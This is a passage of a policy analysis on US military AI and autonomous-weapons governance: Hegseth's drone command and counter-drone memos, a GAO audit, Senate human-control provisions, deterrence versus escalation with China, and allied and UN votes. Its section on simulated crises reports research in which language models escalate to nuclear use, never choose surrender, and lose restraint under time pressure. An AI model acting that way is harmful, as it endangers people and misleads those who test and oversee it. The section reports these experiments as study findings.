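| Career fields in robotics and autonomy | The services, on Hegseth's orders |

Vincent, reporting for DefenseScoop, writes that a new combatant command needs authorization by statute, but the National Law Review says it does not, citing the relevant section of the US Code and President Trump's revival of Space Command in 2019. The National Law Review's account is more specific and more convincing. But a command without its own budget would be much weaker, because it would have to persuade the services to buy what it wanted.

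West and Strasiser set three deadlines in the one-page memorandum of 30 November:

- by 4 December 2026, send guidance to the armed forces and tell the services what to do about robotics careers
- by 31 December 2026, consult Congress about the command's powers
- by 7 January 2027, propose a commander to the president.

They also wrote that if Congress does not pass the necessary law, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could, for instance, delegate some of the drone manager's power over budgets to the command, though a successor could take it back just as easily.

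### Nothing about escalation

The seven-page June memorandum covers details such as staff parking but does not mention human control or escalation. Neither subject appears in the National Law Review's list of duties in the Agincourt memorandum or in the published extracts from the open letter. The command's approved mission, which Vincent quotes from the November memorandum, is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly, keep adapting them, and win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does.

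The omission is defensible, since these papers are about money and organization, and the weapons directive applies whether or not they repeat it. But the manager's office sets safety standards and will influence the directive's replacement, so it is a natural place for someone to study how rivals might interpret a swarm's behaviour. The June memorandum lists the functions the office must staff, and none of them resembles this.

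### Counting delay as a risk

Unauthorized drones had been flying over American bases, and on 28 September Hegseth applied the same reasoning to this problem, blaming slow approvals for the shortage of equipment to stop them. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes Hegseth's five-page memorandum, which requires reviewers to treat any delay in handling a counter-drone request as an operational risk. He also wanted to cut the time for authorizing tested software from months to days or weeks, and ordered a 30-day review of how officials request radio frequencies.

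Under a corrected version of the memorandum dated 5 November, officials must record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Vincent describes no such requirement for officials who approve something dangerous.

Hegseth is right that delay can be harmful. A base that has to wait six months for permission to use a jammer goes without its protection for that time. But a jammer can also disrupt a passing rescue helicopter's radio, which is one reason to review it. In the terms of the destroyer's choice, the new record covers *M*, the harm from failing to stop an attacker, but not *W*, the harm from stopping the wrong thing.

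The memorandum keeps safety and legal reviews. The task force will maintain a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved precautions, so one base can use what another has already learned. That could save a lot of time with little loss of safety. Lawyers still review the weapons, and under the corrected version their completed reviews go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The adviser works for an organization whose spokesman says it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". The legal reviews are particularly important because Directive 3000.09 exempts many supervised base defences from senior approval.

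An anti-drone gun in Kansas is unlikely to start a war, but the method would be more dangerous if the Pentagon extended it to the defences of ships near China, where a mistaken shot could draw missile fire in return. Hegseth has already reused his argument against restrictions once. In July 2025 he wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not hinder lethality, in orders quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge*. He then said in the counter-drone memorandum that the same kind of restrictions would not delay protection.

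### What the auditors found

*Artificial Intelligence*, a 14 October report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, is the best available evidence of how the Pentagon's older rules were working. The GAO checked whether officials were applying the 2021 memorandum's six tenets of responsible AI, which include real-time monitoring and clear oversight.

The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, such as military services and defence agencies, about one AI project each. The department had reported 378 projects by February 2026. Those in the survey included software that recognizes targets automatically and AI agents. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report, gives the main answers:

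| Answer | Officials out of ten |
|---|---|
| Had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment | 6 |
| Said its requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets | 4 |
| Did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment | 3 |

Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) describes the second answer more harshly, reporting that in those four cases no requirements matched the tenets.

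Identifying risks may be a sign that a team has done its job well, and the four teams that had not identified any may deserve more attention. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. Their teams may not have planned monitoring yet.

Ten projects are too few to estimate how common any of these problems is. If GAO had picked them at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 12 and 74 per cent. Because GAO did not pick them at random, even that range may be wrong. The survey shows that requirements out of line with the tenets exist in several parts of the department, but without an earlier survey for comparison, we cannot tell whether the problem grew under Hegseth.

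GAO's findings about staff and unfinished work do not depend on the sample. In 2023 the Pentagon authorized ten posts for its Responsible AI Division, which helps the rest of the department apply the tenets. By February 2026 it had filled three, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganization. The drone manager's office was set up four months later with an exemption from hiring freezes and staff cuts.

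By April 2026, the department had also failed to complete 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Its working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI. During the gap, four parts of the department had problems that they thought more cooperation could have eased. The gap started under Biden, so Hegseth is not responsible for all of it.

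GAO recommended filling the staffing gaps and giving the council a charter with set duties and a meeting schedule. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, but NPR found that it had carried out neither by 22 October. Waiting carried little risk for the Pentagon because the tenets come from a memorandum, which, Czyz pointed out, is weaker than a department instruction.

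The auditors argued that troops adopt AI faster when they have reason to trust it, which was also the Pentagon's case for responsible AI in 2022. They did not ask Hegseth to slow down. If they are right, the seven empty posts are a problem for his strategy as well as a concern for his critics.

### The one new law on waivers

Congress has enacted one modest check on autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the defence secretary to notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* shows that the requirement also covers "any successor directive", so it will still apply if the Pentagon issues the update that Trump ordered.

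The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. The same section adds legal reviews to the yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons, so Congress should be able to see whether lawyers examined a weapon as well as whether senior officials approved it.

However, the law requires notice only of waivers. If a new directive dropped the senior review altogether, there would be no waivers to report. Congress would still learn of the change under the separate duty to report amendments, but could reverse it only by passing a law.

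### The Senate committee's rules

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would write the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and its review process into law. If the draft became law, Hegseth could no longer weaken them by signing a new directive, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them.

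The draft also explains what human judgment requires. Autonomous weapons would have to:

- allow a human operator to supervise them and to intervene or stop them
- have fail-safes that make manual control possible
- give their controllers enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets.

The records could be useful in a crisis. In the South China Sea example, each fleet commander's log showed the other side attacking first. If a record showed that the destroyer's software had classified a falling drone as an attack, Washington could use it to explain the incident to Beijing, although Beijing might not believe it.

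Supervision is harder, because nobody can stop a drone once jamming has cut its link to the operator. The committee's rule could prohibit many of the weapons the Pentagon wants most if it means that an operator must always be able to intervene. It would change much less if a stop button that works while the link is up is enough. Directive 3000.09 does not require supervision of every autonomous weapon, so the stricter reading would go well beyond current policy.

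The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and it also wanted a robotics and autonomous systems command. According to the National Law Review, the committee's version would have its own budget and authority to run operational tests, but less control over purchasing than Hegseth wants for his command.

The draft gives a large role to the Pentagon's independent testing office, which would have to ensure that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. Yet the administration had asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. That request is hard to reconcile with the fiscal 2026 act, which, according to Senator Warren's office, requires the secretary to ask for enough money for the testing office to do its work.

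The draft would ban using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This is a prohibition, whereas section 1638 says only "should not". It would not fully restore the nuclear rule that Trump cancelled in June, because it covers the decision but not the warnings that inform it. The draft also omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

Most of the text comes from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The committee also used large parts of a bill on military AI that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, had written with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. It adopted a proposal by Kelly and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, for a study of whether troops who rely on AI lose essential skills. Operators who lose skills such as reading a radar screen are less able to correct an AI system's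 errors.

None of the provisions Liang describes requires the Pentagon to consider how a rival might respond to a mistake. The closest is a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If officials used it honestly, a record of a ship almost shooting down a stalled drone in the Atlantic could help prevent a fight in the South China Sea.

### Where the fiscal 2027 act stands

None of these rules appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House passed its own version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Güngör, 2026, *US House passes 2027 defense authorization bill*). The committee version of that bill would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and consider many of the same subjects, but leave most of the decisions to the department. Trump had just ordered an update, so this would add little. The House bill, too, includes a system for reporting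 AI incidents (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*), so that idea may have the best chance of surviving negotiations.

The bill has stalled in the Senate, where a motion to begin debate on 14 July received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats blocked it because they objected to Trump's military action against Iran and to the total cost, even though their own senators had written some of the bill's rules. The Senate does not appear to have passed its version since.

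Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*. If Congress does not finish the act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bills lapse and the new Congress must start again. Trump could veto a stricter version. But he is due to receive the Pentagon's choice of officer to lead the Autonomous Warfare Command four days after the new Congress begins, and that officer will need confirmation by a Democratic Senate. At the hearing, senators could ask what human control the command will require and what it would do if one of its swarms attacked by mistake.

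## Whether faster adoption deters China or makes escalation more likely

Supporters of Hegseth's push for speed mostly want to deter China from deliberately attacking Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, while critics mostly fear a war that neither government chose. A faster American force could make a deliberate attack less likely and an unintended war more likely, so much of the dispute is about which effect is larger.

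### How speed might deter an attack on Taiwan

The deterrence argument has four steps:

1. China's leaders will attack only if they expect to win at a price they can accept. Their best chance is to take Taiwan before enough American forces arrive.
2. The American forces nearby depend on a few large bases and ships, which Chinese missiles could hit on the first day. Thousands of cheap drones and uncrewed boats, spread over many places, would be harder to destroy. With AI to find targets when China jams their links, they could attack an invasion fleet within hours.
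3. Chinese planners see this force and conclude that a landing would fail or take months.
4. Beijing does not try.

This is deterrence by denial, in which an attacker holds back because he expects to fail, regardless of any punishment. Elbridge Colby, who became under secretary for policy in 2025, argued for it in his 2021 book *The Strategy of Denial*. Hegseth, who told the Pentagon in January 2026 that "speed wins", is the most prominent advocate of adding speed to this strategy. Outside government, Bondar and Mande of CSIS make a similar case, though they draw mainly on the war in Ukraine.

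RAND gave the argument some support in a study for the US Air Force. It expected American deterrence to become less effective and less stable if the United States fell behind in technology, concepts and doctrine. But it also found that marginal improvements in capability rarely, if ever, decide whether deterrence fails. If so, a drone force able to stop a landing might well deter Beijing, but getting each new chatbot within 30 days of its release probably would not.

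The weakest part of the argument that faster adoption deters China may be the assumption that China would try for a quick victory. In a Taiwan wargame described in War on the Rocks, players favored missile strikes and economic strangulation over a Normandy-style invasion, partly because they could back off if things went badly and resume later. Drones that sink landing craft within hours are much less useful against a blockade that lasts a year. The players also noted that a major landing takes weeks or months of visible preparation, which would give the United States time to move forces. But similar warning signs did not lead the world to deter Russia in 2022, so warning does little to deter an attack without a credible threat to intervene.

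The third step depends on what Beijing can see. The Pentagon has to reveal a swarm for it to deter anyone, but doing so lets Chinese engineers study it and look for ways to defeat it.

The deterrence argument also depends more on buying weapons quickly than on having them act at machine speed. A drone that has lost contact with its operator over the Taiwan Strait may have to pick its own target, but it can often take a minute to choose, and a commander can decide beforehand which area it may search. The Pentagon could buy 100,000 such drones quickly and still be slow to let them fire.

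### How haste might start a war

Critics first argue that if software on one side can order an attack in seconds, officers on the other side have less time to check a warning against a second source. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov had minutes to decide that the warning on his screen was false.

Speed can also favor whichever side shoots first. A commander who expects an enemy's first volley to destroy his aircraft and cut his communications has a reason to strike early, even if he doesn't want a war. His opponent can reason the same way, so each has grounds to fear that the other will strike first. The scattered drones described in the deterrence argument might ease this pressure, because no single volley could destroy them all.

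In a crisis, a government may turn a ship around to show that it wants to calm things down. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) predicted that machines would be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation like this one. Software built to detect attacks might register the ship's new course without recognizing it as a concession.

Rushed systems are also more likely to fail, and the Pentagon has fewer independent testers to catch faults than it had in early 2025. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, one danger analysts foresee is that planners will rely on brittle recommendations whose reasoning they cannot inspect.

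Several people raised concerns about AI and escalation in 2025 and 2026. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let machines launch nuclear weapons, but that arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed could make people more likely to start a nuclear war. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, tested AI systems and said, according to Futurism, "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation."

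*The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who thought the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command and control. His claim was slightly overstated at the time, because the nuclear rule in NSM-25's companion framework was still in force, but Trump cancelled that rule in June 2026.

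There may already have been a near miss. War on the Rocks (2026) reports that in the spring, during the American campaign against Iran, Washington and Beijing came close to war over an intelligence report that AI had produced and that turned out to be false. The article mentions this in one sentence and does not explain how people discovered the error. The episode is much more alarming if someone noticed the error by luck than if an analyst caught it during a routine check, which would be partly reassuring about human oversight.

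### A 30-day crisis in numbers

Suppose the United States and China spend 30 days in a crisis over Taiwan. Each side has a 1 per cent chance per day of a false alarm, such as a sensor reporting a missile that does not exist. All the numbers in this example are invented.

If each side has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each day, two sides over 30 days have 60 chances for one, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent. But people check alarms before acting on them. If they catch 95 per cent of the false ones, the chance that one gets through on a given side and day is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005, and the chance over the whole crisis is 1 − 0.9995⁶⁰, or about 3 per cent. If haste means they catch only 50 per cent, the chance over the whole crisis rises to 1 − 0.995⁶⁰, or about 26 per cent.

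| Share of false alarms that people catch | Chance that at least one gets through | Number of crises that would leave the total risk the same |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.6% | About five times as many |
| 95% | 3% | Same as now |
| 90% | 6% | About half as many |
| 80% | 11% | About a quarter as many |
| 50% | 26% | About a ninth as many |

In the last row, speed would have to make crises nearly nine times rarer to offset the higher risk of escalation in each one. If a Taiwan crisis used to occur every three years, it would have to occur only about once every 26 years.

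A supporter of deterrence could challenge several parts of this calculation, including its assumption that alarms are independent. Real alarms cluster. For example, one faulty software update might cause the same error every day for a week. For a given average rate of alarms, clustering concentrates the errors in fewer crises, so any one crisis is less likely to have an uncaught alarm than the table shows. But alarms can also spread, which makes an uncaught alarm more likely. If American ships scatter because of a false alarm, Chinese software may classify their movement as preparation for an attack.

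The calculation also counts every missed alarm equally, although most would do little harm. A patrol aircraft might take off, find nothing and return. If only one missed alarm in ten led to war, the risk of war by this route would be about 0.3 per cent with careful checks and 3 per cent with hasty ones, a tenfold increase but a difference of less than three percentage points. If the faster force also reduced the chance of a deliberate attack by Beijing during the crisis from 20 per cent to 17 per cent, the two effects would roughly cancel out, even if crises became no rarer.

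The best reply to the escalation argument is that faster adoption deters China, but the strength of that reply depends entirely on how likely a deliberate attack is. If the chance of an attack is 1 per cent, even perfect deterrence could not make up for the extra accidents.

Supporters would also dispute the fall from 95 to 50 per cent. AI can compare several sensors in a second and might help a tired officer catch more false alarms, which would move the United States up the table. The Pentagon could test this by sending crews false alarms in exercises and counting how many they catch with and without the new software.

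### RAND's wargame with thinking machines

RAND's 2020 report drew on a wargame in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had all deployed large numbers of autonomous systems in East Asia. In December 2020, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, described the moves in the game.

| Move | Response |
|---|---|
| The United States uses a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI decision-support system | The carrier is not very modern, so it loses little |
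| Japan and the United States set their warships' missile defences to fully autonomous during an exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands | China watches |
| China's AI sends a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port | The Americans see no point in the move, and the blockade fails |
| China steps up its submarine operations and sinks an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship | Japan and the United States send forces to hunt the submarines |
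| China shoots down uncrewed submarine-hunting aircraft | Japan and the United States sink a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths |
| China fires missiles at the Japanese and American fleets | The fleets suffer casualties and withdraw, and China declares victory |

RAND reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Two other causes stand out in the Sasakawa account: the Americans could not tell what the AI-directed blockade was for, and Chinese players found it easy to attack machines because nobody would die. The Japanese and American side, which had kept people in charge, made the decision that escalated the conflict from destroying machines to killing sailors.

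RAND's analysts thought escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines decide and people are exposed to attack. In their game, Japan and the United States were close to the safer arrangement, and China to the more dangerous one. But the safer arrangement left the allies reacting to Chinese moves, and they ended the game in retreat. Hegseth could cite this as a reason to move faster. Fully autonomous missile defences like the destroyer's in the South China Sea example did no harm in the game, but they never faced a drone stalled overhead.

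RAND called its report exploratory, and it describes a single game in which people decided how imaginary machines would behave. A September 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that wargames normally have few runs and uncontrolled variables, which would be unacceptable in other sciences. *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* (Heath, 2023) argues that games designed to simulate combat are poor tools for studying deterrence or escalation, because political questions need different information. RAND's game is therefore useful for finding ways that a crisis could go wrong, but it cannot show how often they would happen.

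### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can run wargames with language models many more times than with human players. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 in charge of invented countries. In each game the same model played every country, according to Discover, and could do anything from building trade links to launching a nuclear attack. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and a few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

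*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts in 48 teams and three GPT models, each simulating whole teams, handled the same crisis. In the scenario, an American carrier group faces a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. The players advise the president on how to use a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the players must decide what to do next.

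GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was ten, and for the newer GPT-4o it was only nine. The models chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, and the discussions the models simulated had a "farcical harmony".

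The human experts' choices did not differ significantly with the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training, as described in the briefing. If real commanders behave the same way, warning them that software is immature may not make them much more careful.

Those models are now well out of date. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely inspired by the Cold War rivals. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

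GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines is the result most relevant to machine speed. The model used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who had tried only the games without a deadline would have thought the model restrained. The games with deadlines also involved different crises, as Payne points out, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

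Payne also included accidents, which gave an action at the nuclear level a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming a more extreme one. Only the side that suffered the accident knew that it was unintended. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme that an accident escalated to all-out war. GPT-5.2's opponent saw only the result, as the frigate's crew did when the destroyer fired at the drone.

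These rates probably overstate how readily the models would recommend using nuclear weapons to a real government. Payne's rules gave territory to whichever side acted more aggressively, and enough territory won the game, so escalating was often a good strategy. No people played the same game for comparison, and 21 games are too few for precise estimates.

By contrast, a newer and much larger experiment found that models rarely chose to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, changing the country and the wording and asking every question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Threats were more common. The share of answers that chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from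 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so there is no sign that Chinese models are generally more aggressive.

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. Even a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use at each decision would lead to nuclear use in nearly half the games. Payne's rules, or the models' reactions to one another, may explain the rest of the difference.

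Inconsistent advice may be the more serious problem for a commander. The answers to only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts agreed across all five runs. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asked twice could be advised to threaten a nuclear strike and then advised against it. The models also chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, although some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

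The language a model reasons in can also change its recommendation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent gave models nine fixed rounds of a worsening dispute between two invented countries, only one of which has nuclear weapons, and let them decide the tenth. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English. Jensen and colleagues used only English prompts, so a Chinese officer might get different results from the same model.

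### What a simulated crisis can show about a real headquarters

These language-model experiments are evidence about AI that gives advice, since none of them tested the software in a ship's missile defences or a drone's target finder. They are relevant to the Pentagon's Agent Network and GenAI.mil, though the Pentagon's versions of the models may have different instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system as its users will encounter it.

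A headquarters also has officers, lawyers and a chain of command between the model's answer and any attack. They could reject a reckless suggestion. Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what these people would do first, such as asking for more information or sending a private message. But their information may have come from the same AI. A guest on a Lawfare podcast asked what a human in the loop is worth if everything the human knows comes from AI.

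AI advice can also influence planners long before a crisis. The Irregular Warfare Center gives the example of a simulation in which AI finds a pre-emptive strike the best choice in six runs out of ten. Planners may remember that number when they assess a real threat, even though it depends on the simulation's rules. Payne's scoring rule shows how easily this could happen.

Simulations could reduce the danger if used carefully. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI could help leaders explore where escalation tends to get out of control and where they can contain it. But a simulation of the destroyer's encounter, for instance, would rely on guesses about how the frigate's officers would behave. Models that respond the same way whether they are playing pacifists or sociopaths are unlikely to imitate Chinese commanders well. This is also a problem for Project Grant's attempt to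 interpret an opponent's reactions. Human wargames have an advantage here because players can explain how and why they made their decisions, as another article in War on the Rocks points out.

The experiments therefore support the conclusion that language models can give unstable advice and that time pressure can remove restraint that appeared in earlier tests. Both findings are good reasons to test a targeting assistant repeatedly under a deadline before an officer relies on it, but they are not evidence that faster adoption as a whole makes war with China more likely.

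### China's plans before 2025

Chinese military writers use "intelligentized" to describe warfare in which AI helps with everything from finding targets to directing forces. They see it as the successor to "informatized" warfare, which relies on sensors and networks. Some Chinese scholars have also discussed a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for people to control. CNAS (2021) compares this to the American idea of "hyperwar" and warns that leaders who reached that point might be unable to manage escalation or end the war. Chinese thinkers were discussing both the attraction and the danger of machine speed years before Hegseth's memorandum.

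China's plans for AI and military modernization predate the US policy shift of 2025. In July 2017 Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and that October the Communist Party set a goal of largely modernizing its armed forces by 2035. China predicted in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was coming, and at its 2022 congress the party called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

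In November 2014, the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset Strategy", which relied partly on AI and autonomy. Officials in the United States and China have been able to point to each other's plans for at least a decade.

In a 2021 position paper quoted in War on the Rocks, the Chinese government also warned that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation, escalate conflicts and damage strategic stability. The public texts of NSM-25 and NSPM-11 contain no such warning. The article adds that Beijing also sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule. That may give Chinese leaders their own reason to limit what they delegate to machines, though they could still accept a great deal of automation in missile defence.

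### Beijing's reaction to the American push

The clearest official response came on 11 March 2026, when Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin answered a question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of commercial AI. According to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits in war*, he opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance" and called for "human primacy" in military uses. He also objected to "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and warned of a future like that in *The Terminator*.

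Jiang spoke less than two weeks after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* (2026) presents the remarks as a response to that dispute. He did not assess the January strategy in detail. His complaint could mean that Beijing takes the American lead seriously, which would help the deterrence argument. He could equally have been trying to win over other governments, since he also promised to work for international rules through the United Nations. A public statement is easy to make, so it is weak evidence for either reading. It also does not show how much freedom China gives its own weapons.

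According to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026), Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that Washington was militarising AI and that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". Gao does not speak for the government, but if officials share his view, an American lead would make China try harder to catch up, whether or not it also deterred an attack on Taiwan.

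There is little evidence so far that China has reacted to the American strategy. AI is central to China's latest five-year plan, which includes the instruction to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", but this continues the ambition of the 2017 plan. *China acelerará la integración de la IA en sus Fuerzas Armadas* (2026), an August article from the Russian state outlet RT, reported in its headline that China would speed up the integration of AI into its forces, but the defence ministry spokesman it quoted had promised to build an intelligent military system "gradually". Better evidence would be a jump in spending on autonomous weapons after January 2026, an earlier target date or an order that cited the American strategy, but none of these has come to light.

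The most likely explanation is that China's programmes were already under way and have continued. This supports Hegseth's case in one respect, because American restraint alone would probably not have stopped them. It also means the Chinese frigate's software will probably get faster whatever the Pentagon does. The chance of an uncaught false alarm depends on the checks on both ships, and the United States controls only the checks on its own ship.

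## How allied governments responded

The United States would probably fight alongside allies in a war over Taiwan, so the rules they follow also matter. Since 2025, most allies have kept voting for and signing limits on military AI that Washington now opposes, while buying AI for their own forces. Few have said much publicly about Hegseth's strategy, and their votes, signatures and purchases are better evidence of their policies than speeches.

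### Who signed in A Coruña

A summit on responsible military AI ended in A Coruña, Spain, on 5 February 2026, four weeks after Hegseth signed the strategy. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration, and the United States and China were not among them, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Around 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the results of the earlier summits in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

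More governments had joined by July, when *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026) listed 45, including Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The list included 24 of NATO's 32 members. The eight missing were the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia.

A government's failure to sign doesn't prove that it agrees with Washington. New Zealand, Brazil and Mexico didn't sign either, and all three want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing policies more concrete than those of 2023 and 2024.

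REAIM (2026), the summit process, published a non-binding declaration that lists miscalculation and escalation among the risks of military AI. Its signatories asked states to consider "crisis-communication arrangements" to reduce the risk of unintended escalation. The main American AI documents, under both Biden and Trump, contain no escalation warning in this strict sense. The signatories also agreed that decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", so the declaration covers the targeting software that Directive 3000.09 appears to leave out.

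It is unclear whether the United States still promotes its 2023 Political Declaration. It has not announced a withdrawal, but there is no public record of a new meeting of the endorsing states or a new campaign for signatures since Trump returned to office. When he rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026, he also cancelled the instruction that American agencies follow the declaration. The A Coruña text mentions several parallel efforts, mostly at the United Nations, but not the Political Declaration.

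### Votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on draft resolutions each autumn before the full Assembly does. The 2025 counts below come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), the 2024 count from the United Nations, and the 2026 count from Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

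| Subject | Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | 2024, committee | 165 | 2 | 6 | For |
| Military AI | 2025, committee | 163 | 5 | 5 | Against |
| Military AI | 2025, full Assembly | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against |
| AI in nuclear command | 2025, committee | 115 | 8 | 44 | Against |
| AI in nuclear command | 2025, full Assembly | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against |
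| Autonomous weapons | 2025, committee | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| Autonomous weapons | 2025, full Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |
| Autonomous weapons | October 2026, committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

No counts from 2026 have come to light for the other two subjects.

In 2024 only North Korea and Russia voted against the UN resolution on military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States, Burundi and Israel joined them a year later. It gives 166 votes in favour instead of 163. Support hardly changed, and no other NATO member voted against the resolution. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two summits, led the effort to pass it.

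The American delegation said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution only urged states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI and provided for a three-day exchange of views, held in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. This was the first such gathering under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Washington was worried about what might follow, and a government that opposes any international control of AI has some reason to object early. Its allies evidently saw little risk in three days of talks.

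The resolution on autonomous weapons goes further by urging states to negotiate rules. In October 2026, 163 states voted for it. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. No US treaty ally in Europe or Asia voted against it.

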